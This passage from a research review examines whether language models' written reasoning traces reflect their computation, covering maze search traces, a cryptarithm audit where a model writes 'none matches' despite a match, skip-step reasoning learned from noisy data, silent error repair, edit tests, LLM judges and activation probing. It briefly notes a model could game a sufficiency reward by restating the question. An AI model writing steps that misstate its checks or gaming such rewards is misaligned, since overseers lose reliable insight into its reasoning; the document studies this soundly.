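The companion study *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) examined the common assumption that a long trace means a model is working hard on a difficult problem. It used an exact measure of difficulty, the number of operations A* needs to solve a maze, and compared this with the length of traces from a model trained on Wilson mazes. The two tended to rise together on Wilson mazes, but the correlation was weaker across other types of maze and disappeared on Searchformer-style mazes.

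They also gave the model 100 grids with no walls, and it solved 5. On some of the easiest, it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a valid path. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how much a maze resembles the training mazes, not on how much computation the maze requires.

An empty grid is easy for a person, but it was unlike anything the model had seen in training, so the failures mainly show poor generalization. The length comparison also partly overlaps with the validity results, because a model that copies A* correctly will write a trace of about A*'s length, while a model that goes wrong can write one of any length. The missing correlation on unfamiliar mazes is therefore largely another sign that the model no longer follows the algorithm. The narrower practical lesson for larger models, which don't imitate a known algorithm,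 is that a long trace may mean that the problem is hard or only that it is unfamiliar.

### A pretrained model and a different kind of task

Results from small models trained only on mazes may not apply to large language models, so Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the swap test on Qwen3-8B-base, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it further on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* operations written as English sentences. Without this training, the model solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes.

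| Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Validity among right answers (correct traces) | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first search | 78.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 0.7% |

The researchers call these results preliminary and read them as a sign that their findings can carry over to pretrained models, because the swapped model did far better than the untrained one without writing a single valid trace. But the path-only model is the fairer comparison, and it did at least as well as the swapped model on every type except the Searchformer-style mazes, where both failed almost completely. Irrelevant traces gave this model no clear benefit. It may already have known enough about grids and coordinates,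 which would support the idea that swapped traces helped the small models by teaching them such things. (Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen may have practiced on mazes before.)

Correct traces raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3% on depth-first mazes, which the model had not trained on, while swapped traces lowered it slightly. On the first three maze types, every right answer also came with a valid trace, so Transformers that write searches do not always show a weak link between trace validity and accuracy. On drunkard's-walk mazes, however, the path-only model did best, and two-thirds of the correct-trace model's right answers came with invalid traces. The pretrained model's traces, like the small models', became unreliable when the mazes changed enough.

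The swap test also gives a different result in arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, trained small models on word problems and found that those trained on swapped traces did slightly worse than those trained without traces. On problems longer than those in training, the model trained on swapped traces was barely more accurate than one that always answers zero, while the model trained on correct traces stayed well above that level. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed only the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas longer arithmetic problems add steps that depend on one another. A model can skip the written steps only if it can do the whole computation without them.

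## Traces with correct arithmetic and wrong conclusions

A trace can also fail within a single line, when the calculation is right but the conclusion is wrong. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, audited thousands of lines from a model trained on puzzle solutions. The model calculated almost perfectly but often drew conclusions that contradicted the numbers it had just written.

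### Nine tasks with known solvers

The puzzles come from a 2026 NVIDIA contest. Every team started from the same 30-billion-parameter model and could submit only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without changing its original ones. The model had 7,680 tokens per puzzle and, according to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* (2026), could not call outside programs during the test.

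Each of the nine tasks has its own puzzle generator. Patel worked out how the generators operate and wrote a solver for each task that outputs its steps in words. The model then trained on these written steps, which used different values from the test puzzles.

| Task | Original model | Solver | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 95.9% | 100% | About 100% |
| Unit conversion | 74.5% | 100% | About 100% |
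| Falling objects | 58.5% | 100% | About 100% |
| Word cipher | 30.6% | 100% | About 99% |
| Bit manipulation | 8.0% | 98.9% | 67.8% |
| Equations, familiar operator | 28.7% | 95.1% | 83% |
| Equations, new operator | 3.7% | 20.6% | 18% |
| Cryptarithms, familiar operator | 0.3% | 71% | 1–7% |
| Cryptarithms, new operator | 0% | 59% | 2% |

A "new" operator never appears in the puzzle's worked examples, so even the solver has to guess what it does. The gap between solver and model is largest on cryptarithms with familiar operators. Patel tried eleven ways of writing out the search in these puzzles, as well as reinforcement learning, but accuracy never rose above 7%.

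### Why cryptarithms need search

A cryptarithm is a calculation with symbols in place of digits. In the contest version, the generator randomly assigns ten symbols to the ten digits, so a symbol's appearance is unrelated to its value. The generator also hides which operation each operator symbol stands for, and it may write all the numbers backward.

Suppose one example is AB ? CB = DEB, where each letter stands for a digit. If the hidden operation is addition, B + B must end in B, so B is 0. If it is multiplication, B could be 0, 1, 5 or 6. If the numbers are written backward, B isn't the ones digit. The solver has to assume an operation, a direction and some digits, test them against the other examples, and go back when they conflict.

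There are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten digits to ten symbols, though the solver can rule out most of them early. It answered 71% of the puzzles, and about a quarter are ambiguous even with unlimited search. A second program worked only forward, narrowing each symbol's possible digits without guessing, and solved 1 of 659 puzzles.

### The line-by-line audit

Patel took 100 transcripts of puzzles that the model had not trained on, 7,566 lines in all, and scored each line on three questions: whether it copied the symbols correctly, whether its arithmetic was right, and whether its conclusion followed from the numbers on the line.

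The search depends on lines that eliminate a candidate. In the commonest type, with 390 lines, the model lists the possible last digits of a result, writes that none matches the target, and drops the candidate. The arithmetic was right on all 390 lines, but the conclusion followed on only 34.9% of them, or 136. On the other 254, the model dropped a candidate that matched by its own numbers. On three rarer types of elimination line, the arithmetic was right 97–100% of the time and the conclusion 16–57% of the time. (The paper also gives the upper figure as 51%.)

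In one line in the paper, the model tests whether a hidden operation could be multiplication. The second number and the result both end in 4, so the model needs a digit whose product with 4 ends in 4. It writes "6*4 ends 4", which is correct and is the match it needs. It then lists three more products, concludes "none matches" and drops multiplication, which was the right operation.

A checker that only recomputes each product would pass this line. To find the fault, it also has to compare the listed last digits with the target. Across the 390 lines, checking only the arithmetic would find no errors, although the model got more than nine in ten of these puzzles wrong. Checking the inferences would find 254 errors. The comparison is easy to program, but the checker has to treat "none matches" as a claim to test and not as commentary. In its review of the finished contest, NVIDIA similarly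 recommends that developers check each step in training data and look for traces that reach the right answer by invalid reasoning.

The figure of 34.9% is the share of "none matches" statements that were true. Because this type of line is defined partly by its conclusion, the figure excludes lines on which the model found a match and kept the candidate. It therefore doesn't show that the model always writes "none matches" regardless of the numbers. Testing whether the phrase depends on the numbers would require comparing how often it follows a list with a match and how often it follows a list without one.

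The audit also doesn't measure how much the answer, or any step in the trace, depends on earlier steps. If later lines treat the candidate as eliminated, the answer may depend heavily on the phrase "none matches", even though the phrase doesn't depend on the products before it. Testing this would require changing the numbers and the conclusion separately.

### A phrase learned without its test

Patel attributes the fault to fine-tuning, in which the model sees the correct trace up to some point and predicts the next token. The solver wrote these traces, so "none matches" appears only where nothing matches. On this account, the model learns where the phrase usually appears, not the comparison that justifies it. When it writes its own traces, it puts the phrase there whatever the numbers are.

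This problem did not show up in the training measurements. The model's prediction error on the training traces fell almost to zero in repeated runs, while its accuracy on new puzzles stayed at 7% or below. In another experiment, Patel trained the model on traces whose opening words differed from its usual style. When given the correct preceding text, the model predicted these traces with 92–95% fidelity, but it never started one on its own. An auditor therefore has to examine traces the model writes unaided.

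The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because solver-written traces contain only true conclusions on every task, including those the model learned almost perfectly. The cryptarithm traces also contained lines where a candidate matched and the solver kept it, so the model needed some way to predict how each line would end. It may have used an easier cue than the comparison or memorized the traces, since most runs used only a few thousand traces and repeated them at least twice. Patel recommends making each conclusion restate its evidence, but one of the eleven designs did this for elimination lines and still stayed within the same 1–7% range.

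Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, identify distribution drift and a lack of embedded search as related obstacles to learning from written reasoning. Distribution drift occurs when a model's own text departs from the kind of text it trained on. A wrong elimination in a cryptarithm could cause this drift because it leaves the model in a position that no correct solver trace contains.

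### Revealing the key

To test whether the need for search caused the failure, Patel put part or all of the symbol key into the prompt and fine-tuned the model again.

| Key in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Half | 4.8% (2 of 42) |
| All | 57.1% (24 of 42) |

With the full key, the model can translate the symbols into digits and work forward. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the full key is 42% to 71%, far above the other results. The 3% probably comes from an earlier, larger test, since one right answer in 42 would be 2.4%, but this makes little difference when the gap is more than 50 points.

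The result for half the key is harder to interpret. If half means five of the ten symbols, only 120 assignments of the rest remain, yet accuracy barely changed. Patel concludes that a forward derivation has to cover the whole problem, because the fault returns if any search remains. But even with the full key, the model has to try a few possibilities for the hidden operation and reading direction. It also has to do this on the equation task, where it did well. The model therefore seems able to learn a short search over operations, but it did not learn a search over symbols, in which each assignment restricts the others.

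The control also shortens the puzzle and resolves some of the ambiguity, so it changes more than the need for search. Patel reports the control's effect on accuracy but not a new line audit, so we don't know whether the model's conclusions began to follow from the evidence once it had the key.

Patel goes further and argues that no faithful forward trace exists for such a puzzle, so the model can only learn an unfaithful one. The premise is nearly true of cryptarithms, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a trace can accurately record a search by writing down each guess, the contradiction it leads to and the return to an earlier point. Lehnert and colleagues' maze models reproduced A*'s search logs over thousands of tokens, so Transformers can learn to write out at least some searches. But *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025) found that Transformers had more trouble learning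 to search as graphs grew larger, and that neither more parameters nor writing out the search solved the problem.

### Searches that models did learn

The bit-manipulation task shows how much the form of a trace matters. In each puzzle, the model sees pairs of eight-digit binary strings and must work out the rule that links each pair, then apply it to a new string. The rule combines up to three shifted or rotated copies of the input. After training on Patel's handwritten traces, the model scored about 5–6%, no better than before, apparently because the traces stated the rule without showing how to find it.

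Patel then took a partly trained model that solved 52.6% of the puzzles and trained it on its own traces that ended in right answers. After two rounds, accuracy reached 67.8%. Patel argues that the model's own successful traces contain searches it can carry out and conclusions that follow from the evidence. But the filter checked only the final answers, and the maze experiments showed that a right answer can come from an invalid trace. Length may explain much of the gain, because the share of attempts that hit the token limit fell by 18.4 percentage points, more than the 15.2-point rise in accuracy.

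Another team in the contest got much further with solver-written traces. In *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model to look for the input positions that affect each output digit. If two cases differ in only one position and have different outputs, that position must matter. The model proposes a set of positions and looks for a collision, two cases that agree on all of those positions but have different outputs. A collision proves that the set is incomplete, so the model backtracks and tries another.

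This model solved 96.1% of 1,602 puzzles. On rules that combine three copies of the input, it solved 93.8%, compared with 50.3% for Patel's best model. It backtracked at least once on 279 of the 1,574 puzzles the team counted, and more than five times on 83. The limit that Patel attributed to the base model on these rules therefore came largely from the traces, and the title of Patel's paper is too broad.

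However, the result doesn't show that the same model could learn the cryptarithm search. About 82% of the bit puzzles needed no backtracking, and their examples often reveal directly which positions matter. In the training traces, a program also supplied the result of each collision check, and training did not require the model to predict it. It is unclear whether a program also supplied these results when Agnihotri and colleagues measured the 96.1%. If it did, the model never had to decide whether a candidate had failed, which is the step that went wrong in the cryptarithms.

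The contest winners raised cryptarithm accuracy by moving most of the search out of the trace. They listed 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols that an equation can have, along with the operations and digits that fit each pattern, and trained the model to memorize the list. At test time, the model recalled the candidates for one equation and checked them against the others. The team scored 92% across all tasks, while Patel's best score was about 86%. One participant instead trained a model on the search itself, including contradictions and backtracking, but NVIDIA gives no score for that attempt.

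### Limits of the cryptarithm evidence

The audit and the controls come from one author and one contest, usually with a single training run per setting. The adapters had about 880 million trainable weights, under 3% of the model's size, so retraining the whole model might have worked better. Patel also fine-tuned three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, on the same cryptarithm traces, and they solved 1–4% of the puzzles. The failure therefore occurs in more than one architecture, but all of these tests used small adapters on small or medium-sized models.

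The evidence about larger models is much weaker. Patel gave 20 puzzles each to DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, without fine-tuning either. DeepSeek solved one. The NVIDIA model solved none and ran out of tokens every time, so its score shows little about what it could do with a higher token limit. Even if it had not run out of tokens, a score of 0 out of 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. Neither model is as capable as the strongest ones of late 2026.

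These traces are misleading, because the model writes "none matches" about a test it apparently didn't carry out. But they don't show a model hiding its reasoning. The final answers were nearly always wrong too, and nothing suggests that the model was doing a correct computation it didn't write down. It had failed to learn the procedure, which is a different fault from reaching right answers by a shortcut while writing steps it doesn't use.

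### Learning to ignore a noisy step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong observed that second fault under controlled conditions in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* They trained small Transformers from scratch on calculations with one written intermediate step, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. The result is 96, not −1, because the numbers wrap around at 97, as hours do on a clock.

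The researchers corrupted some of the two million training examples. Prompt noise replaced one of the two factors in the opening expression with a random number, and reasoning noise did the same to the product in the written step. The final answer was always correct for the original calculation, so the model did best by using whichever expression was more reliable.

The stricter of the study's two definitions of faithfulness requires that the step and the answer both be correct and that the answer depend only on the written step. To test this, the researchers replaced the product in the step with a random number. They call the reasoning stepwise if the answer changes to match the new number, and skip-step if it still matches the opening expression.

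| Prompt noise | Reasoning noise | Behavior after 62,500 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Stepwise |
| 10% | 10% | Mixed, with nearly random answers when the two expressions disagree |
| 1% | 10% | Skip-step |

With little or no noise, the models learned to use the written step. Unfaithfulness stayed near zero until reasoning noise passed a threshold, then rose sharply. The threshold depended on prompt noise and was higher than it, so the models kept using the written step even when it was slightly less reliable than the prompt.

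In the run with 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise, the model first became stepwise and reached about 90% accuracy, the most it could get by relying on a written step that is wrong 10% of the time. After the mixed stage, it learned to calculate from the prompt, which raised accuracy to about 99%. Further training therefore improved the answers but made the written steps irrelevant to them, a change that an auditor tracking only accuracy would have missed.

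The researchers attribute the early preference for the written step to simplicity, since finishing from the step takes one operation and starting over takes two. With a longer opening expression, the models tolerated more reasoning noise before switching. That experiment also used a smaller range of numbers, so the expression's length may not fully explain the difference. The timing of the stages and even the final behavior varied between training sets drawn from the same distribution. A five-layer model switched to skip-step reasoning much sooner than the standard three-layer one.

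Noise in the training traces can't explain the cryptarithm failures, because Patel's solvers generated those traces without errors. Another difference is that the small Transformers could learn to do both operations at once, which let them ignore the written step. Nothing suggests that the cryptarithm model had a similar way to avoid the search.

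## Editing a step and checking whether the answer follows

Nothing showed that the small Transformers had learned to ignore a noisy step until the researchers replaced a number in that step and checked the answer. Arithmetic and puzzles suit this kind of test because a program can compute what the answer should become after the edit. Suppose a model writes 3 + 4 = 7 and then 7 × 2 = 14. An experimenter changes the 7 in the first line to an 8, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model relies on the step, it will answer 16. An answer of 15 would show that the edit affected the answer, but not that the model calculated with the 8. The 2023 corruption tests mostly couldn't distinguish these two cases.

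The test also works when the original answer is wrong. If the model had first written 3 + 4 = 6 and answered 12, changing the 6 to an 8 should still lead to 16. An auditor can therefore score every trace for reliance, including those with errors.

### Edits to a model's own multiplication

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) ran this test on long multiplication. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write out every digit and carry, then changed one number in its trace and had it finish the calculation. With four-digit factors, the model's answer matched the one recomputed from the changed number in 7,383 of 9,999 cases (73.8%). For example, when they changed a carry from 2 to 4, the model's result for 8493 × 7 rose from 59451 to 59471, which is correct given the new carry.

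The other 2,616 cases are not all evidence against reliance. In 767 of them, the model added up its partial results incorrectly, so it may have used the edited number and made a mistake later. In the largest group, 1,291 cases, the model took a shortcut, usually where one factor was 0 or 1. In one of these, the researchers changed a carry in 7967 × 1000, and the model copied 7967 into the result instead of assembling it from the digits it had just written. A model can rely on its written steps for the hard parts of a calculation and bypass them for the easy parts, so editing one step per trace gives little evidence about whether the model relied on the rest.

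### Ignoring a step or repairing it

If the model in the small example still answers 14 after the edit, it may have ignored the first line. Or it may have read the 8, noticed that 3 + 4 is 7, and corrected the error. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) treats a recovery as faithful if the model points out the error and as unfaithful if it doesn't.

Silent recovery is common. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a trace, ending in an arithmetic mistake, and had four open-weight reasoning models continue it. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. After the planted line 3 + 4 = 6, a 32-billion-parameter model concluded in its trace that she earns $20. Its final reply then calculated 3 + 4 = 7 and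 gave the right answer, $18, without mentioning the mistake. On school word problems like this one, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family reached the right answer after a wrong trace in 55–78% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 20% and corrected the mistake within the trace in 43%.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally. They hid the question to test whether the models were instead ignoring the trace and solving the problem from scratch. The R1 models still recovered in 41–67% of cases, which shows that they used information from the trace. But the trace still contained the 3, the 4, the 16 and the price, so a model could have solved the problem from those numbers without detecting the wrong sum.

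A more informative edit would change the line to 3 + 5 = 8, which is a correct sum. A model that had been repairing bad arithmetic should then answer 16, while a model that ignores the line will still answer 14. An answer of 14 would leave some doubt, because the model might have noticed that the 5 doesn't match the 4 in the question and corrected it. Hiding the original numbers everywhere would show whether the model can use the step at all, but a model that uses the step when it has no alternative may still ignore it when the original numbers are visible.

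Models' activations also provide some evidence of repair. If a model ignored the edited line, its activations should be about the same whichever number the line contains. Phan and colleagues found that activations differed clearly between replies that followed planted errors and ordinary replies, even when both gave the right answer. Adding that difference to the activations of Qwen3-4B raised its accuracy on the word problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. This suggests that the model reacts to the error in at least some recoveries. But the same adjustment also changed accuracy on problems without planted errors, so it may affect carefulness in general.

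Models don't always recover from a wrong step. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step typically lowered accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4%, and only the largest Qwen3 model was unaffected. The models tested were mainly open-weight, because closed models' interfaces generally don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning trace.

### Editing the task instead of the trace

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, get around this restriction by editing the task. Their tasks are arithmetic graphs, in which each step applies an integer operation to earlier values. A program called the executor runs the steps in order and computes the right answer. To edit a task, they replace one step with a fixed value, such as "S3 = 12 (given)", and the executor recomputes everything that depends on it. Because the 12 is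 given, the line contains no mistake for the model to correct.

The model solves the original and edited tasks in separate runs. Its answer to the original task is correct if it matches the executor's original result. The model complies if its answer to the edited task matches the recomputed result. A missing or unreadable answer to the edited task counts as a failure to comply.

Compliance is weaker evidence than a successful edit to the model's own trace, because the model writes a new trace for the edited task and could reach the new answer without using it. A high score shows that the answer responds properly to a changed value, but not that the model used the written steps to reach that answer. However, the study's main result is about which cases an auditor counts, and it applies to both kinds of edit.

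### The selection gap

Some studies of faithfulness examine only traces that ended in a right answer. Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found this restriction in an analysis of competition mathematics and in another of multiple-choice exam questions. The restriction may exclude muddled traces, but it can also change the score considerably. Suppose an auditor edits 100 traces and gets these results.

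| | Complies | Doesn't comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right original answer | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong original answer | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| All traces | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The score is 60/80, or 75%, on the right answers and 65% on all traces, so leaving out the wrong answers adds 10 points. Pan and Pan give a formula for this gap. Let A be 1 if the model complies and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if the original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

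gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is the share of traces that are both compliant and right, minus the product of the share that are compliant and the share that are right. Here it is 0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.08. Dividing by the share of right answers gives 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10, or 10 points. The formula is an identity, so it holds regardless of how the model works.

The gap simplifies to the share of wrong answers times the compliance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, which here is 0.20 × (75% − 25%) = 10 points. It is zero if every answer is right or if the model complies equally often in both groups, and negative if the model complies more often after wrong answers.

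Pan and Pan measured the gap in August 2026 on four models that got some of the original tasks wrong. The largest run used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

| Model | Tasks | Original answers right | Compliance, all tasks | Compliance, right answers only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
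| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

All four gaps are positive, but the last two could easily be due to chance. Across all four models, the odds of complying were 1.7 times as high when the original answer was right, and the association remained significant without GLM-5.3. The ranking also depends on which cases are counted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first when all tasks are counted but third when only right answers are, although the top three are then within a point of each other.

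### What accounts for the gap

Part of the gap comes from the length of the tasks. GLM-5.3's solve rate fell from 75% on tasks with one editable operation to 30% on tasks with 11, and its compliance rate fell from 92% to 55%. Keeping only right answers therefore keeps a larger share of the short tasks, where compliance tends to be higher. Pan and Pan group the tasks by number of operations and split the covariance into differences between groups and differences within them. The differences between groups account for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points, with an interval of 27% to 69%. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is 21.9%, but too uncertain to be useful.

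The number of operations is a crude measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3's compliance was lowest, at 32%, on tasks with seven operations, even though other tasks were longer. When the researchers grouped the same tasks by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the lowest compliance was 26.6%. Neither figure shows that difficulty causes the gap.

Pan and Pan leave the remaining 57.2% unexplained. Arithmetic ability may explain some of it, since the original and edited tasks share many calculations and a model that gets one task right is more likely to get the other right. But ability can't explain every failure to comply. Qwen3.8-Max solved all 20 of its original tasks but complied on only 12, even though the edit removes a calculation.

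Compliance after a wrong answer is also hard to interpret. GLM-5.3 complied on 43% of the tasks it had originally got wrong. If the edit replaced the step where the model had made its mistake, the edited task would have been easier than the original. Even so, Pan and Pan recommend scoring all traces whenever a program can compute the expected answer, because scoring only traces with right answers covers a different set of cases. In simulations with extreme assumptions, scoring only those traces made the less reliant of two models look more reliant.

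### Reliance after training on answers alone

Auditors can also test whether a model relies on its trace by cutting the trace short, which doesn't require recomputing the answer. Yu and colleagues did this in their 40-task study of models rewarded only for their answers. They scored causal importance as the average distance between the probability of the final answer after each cut and its probability after the full trace. A score of zero means the trace made no difference to the answer.

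Yu and colleagues' other measure, sufficiency, concerns what an outside reader can get from the trace. They removed the answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. A trace is sufficient if this verifier gives the same answer both times. They acknowledge that the test is lenient, because a trace can pass without containing every step. The test also doesn't measure validity, because a trace with false steps that clearly lead to a wrong answer would pass.

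The tasks include small Sudokus, the Tower of Hanoi, cryptarithms and matrix operations. During training, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance fell on 19. In a run with a Llama model on futoshiki, a number puzzle, the trace shrank to the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here".

Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Hard competition mathematics, tested separately, showed a similar pattern, with accuracy rising from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This is probably because training preserves useful traces on tasks the model can't solve without them. Where both scores ended below 0.15, models trained to write a trace were on average about 5 points less accurate than models trained to answer directly, but they were 18 points more accurate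 where either score ended high.

Training the model briefly on good traces first raised both scores substantially. On eight tasks where both had been close to zero, 64 traces written by o3-mini were enough to raise final causal importance from 0.05 to about 0.4 and final sufficiency from under 0.1 to about 0.65. Larger sets of traces also raised final accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

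The other remedy, rewarding the model for either measure, needs no expert traces. It improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could game the sufficiency reward by repeating the question in its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces with restatements of the question removed, and the gains remained. Rewarding one measure also generally raised the other, which would be less likely if the model had only learned to exploit a single score.

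However, cutting a trace removes both its content and the extra computation that the tokens allow. If meaningless filler helped a model, as it may have in the maze experiments, it would also count as causally important under this test. Changing one value while keeping the length the same avoids this problem, but it requires a task where someone can compute the expected answer.

### Language models as judges

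When no program can check a step, researchers often ask a language model to judge it. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured how well this works by planting errors in known places. They took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. They then had a language model rewrite one step near the middle of each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. One edit changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true but doesn't follow.

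In one test, the judge saw the steps up to and including the rewritten one and decided whether that last step followed. In another, it read the whole solution and had to name the faulty step. The researchers also ran both tests on the unedited solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | Rewritten step caught | False alarms on sound steps | Exact step named in full solution | False alarms on sound solutions |
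|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

False alarms matter more than the high detection rates in an audit, where most steps may be sound. If 100 of 1,000 steps are faulty, o4-mini would flag about 92 of the faulty steps and 94 of the 900 sound ones, so about half of its warnings would be wrong. Every judge also flagged at least 40% of the full solutions that contained no error. When the judges found a problem, they tended to place it too early.

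o4-mini caught errors more often in steps with many mathematical symbols than in steps written mostly in words. This is awkward, because a program can often check the symbols, and auditors need a judge mainly for the words. The judges also rarely noticed missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. The reference score was 2.17, though it came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the full solution.

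All three judges date from 2025, and the researchers used only one prompt per task, so newer models or better prompts may do better.

Judges may also approve a trace because its final answer is right. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes edits that test for this by corrupting the steps and the answer separately. One edit changes a number in the middle of a solution but leaves the right answer in place, so a judge that looks only at the answer would still accept it. Another replaces the right answer with the same wrong number wherever it appears, which keeps the solution consistent with its wrong conclusion. If a judge accepts more wrong answers after this edit than after a change to the final answer alone, it is rewarding consistency.

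## Reading the puzzle state from a model's activations

Editing a trace tests whether the answer depends on what the model wrote, but it reveals little about what the model worked out without writing it down, such as which digits are still possible in a Sudoku cell. To find that out, researchers examine activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. In puzzles, activations often contain correct information that the trace leaves out, but showing that the model uses this information is harder.

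### Probing and patching

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on thousands of puzzles, saves the activations at a chosen layer and token, and labels each saved activation with a fact about the puzzle, such as whether row 1 contains a 4. A linear probe, the most common kind, learns one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Because a linear probe can do very little computation, high accuracy on new puzzles means the model has probably already put the fact into an easily readable form.

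A model may not use a fact that researchers can read from its activations. The fact may be a by-product of another calculation or merely accompany something else that the model tracks. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation and check the effect on the output. In patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. Suppose a model solves a problem with 12 boxes of 8 pens, then the same problem with 13 boxes. A researcher takes the activation that seems to hold the number of boxes in the second run and copies it into the first. If the answer changes from 96 to 104, the model used that activation as the number of boxes. If it stays at 96, the model probably got the number from somewhere else. In steering, a related method, the researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to the activation, for example to push it toward what a probe reads as "yes".

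Puzzles suit both methods because the known puzzle state provides the labels for the probes and a program can compute what the model should answer after a patch.

### Candidates that a Sudoku model doesn't write

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained a Transformer from scratch on Sudokus filled in by a conventional solver. The solver used seven strategies that people also use. Two of them place a digit, and the other five rule digits out. The training data recorded only the placements and never listed a cell's candidates (the digits still possible there). Linear probes could still read each cell's candidates from the model's activations, and these matched the solver's lists.

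The order of the steps made a large difference. A model trained to fill in the cells from top left to bottom right solved 7.2% of puzzles, while one trained on the solver's order solved 87.18%. Tracking several partial solutions at once raised this to 94.21%. When the researchers told the model which cell to fill next, it got 99.02% of cells right, so choosing the cell was harder than choosing the digit.

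### Rows, columns and boxes

Probes alone can't show whether such a model uses the candidates, so Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) combined probes with interventions in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained an eight-layer Transformer on traces for 2.7 million Sudokus. Each step in a trace is a placement, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5, or a marker that opens or abandons a guess. The traces don't include reasons for the steps. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

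The researchers trained three sets of probes at the token that ends the list of clues, before the model has placed any digits.

| What the probes read | Number of probes | Best accuracy | Where they reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit a cell contains | 81 | About 80% | Layers 4 to 7 |
| Which digits are candidates for a cell | 729 | 100% | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Whether a row, column or box contains a digit | 243 | 100% | Layer 4 onward |

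So the model seems to organize the board by the groups of cells that the rules apply to. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if the cell's row, column and box all lack that digit, so the candidates follow from the facts in the last row of the table. Those facts don't determine what a cell contains, though. If a cell's row, column and box all contain a 4, the 4 may be in that cell or in other cells.

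A low probe score at one token doesn't show that the information is unavailable to the model. The model can still get the clues from the text, so it may not need to store each cell's contents again. An auditor who had probed only individual cells might have underestimated how well the model represented the board.

The model's activations also reflect changes to the grid as the model fills it in. At later points in the trace, the same row, column and box probes still separated present digits from absent ones almost perfectly, although their original thresholds no longer fit because the grid had filled up.

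To test whether the model uses these facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow ran it on 300 grids, before and after one more digit was placed in each. They then copied into the earlier run only the parts of the later activation that mark the new digit as present in its row, column and box. If the model uses these facts, it should stop favoring that placement, which would now appear to break the rules. The placement's score fell at every layer, most of all at layer 4, and the model's first choice changed in about 99% of cases.

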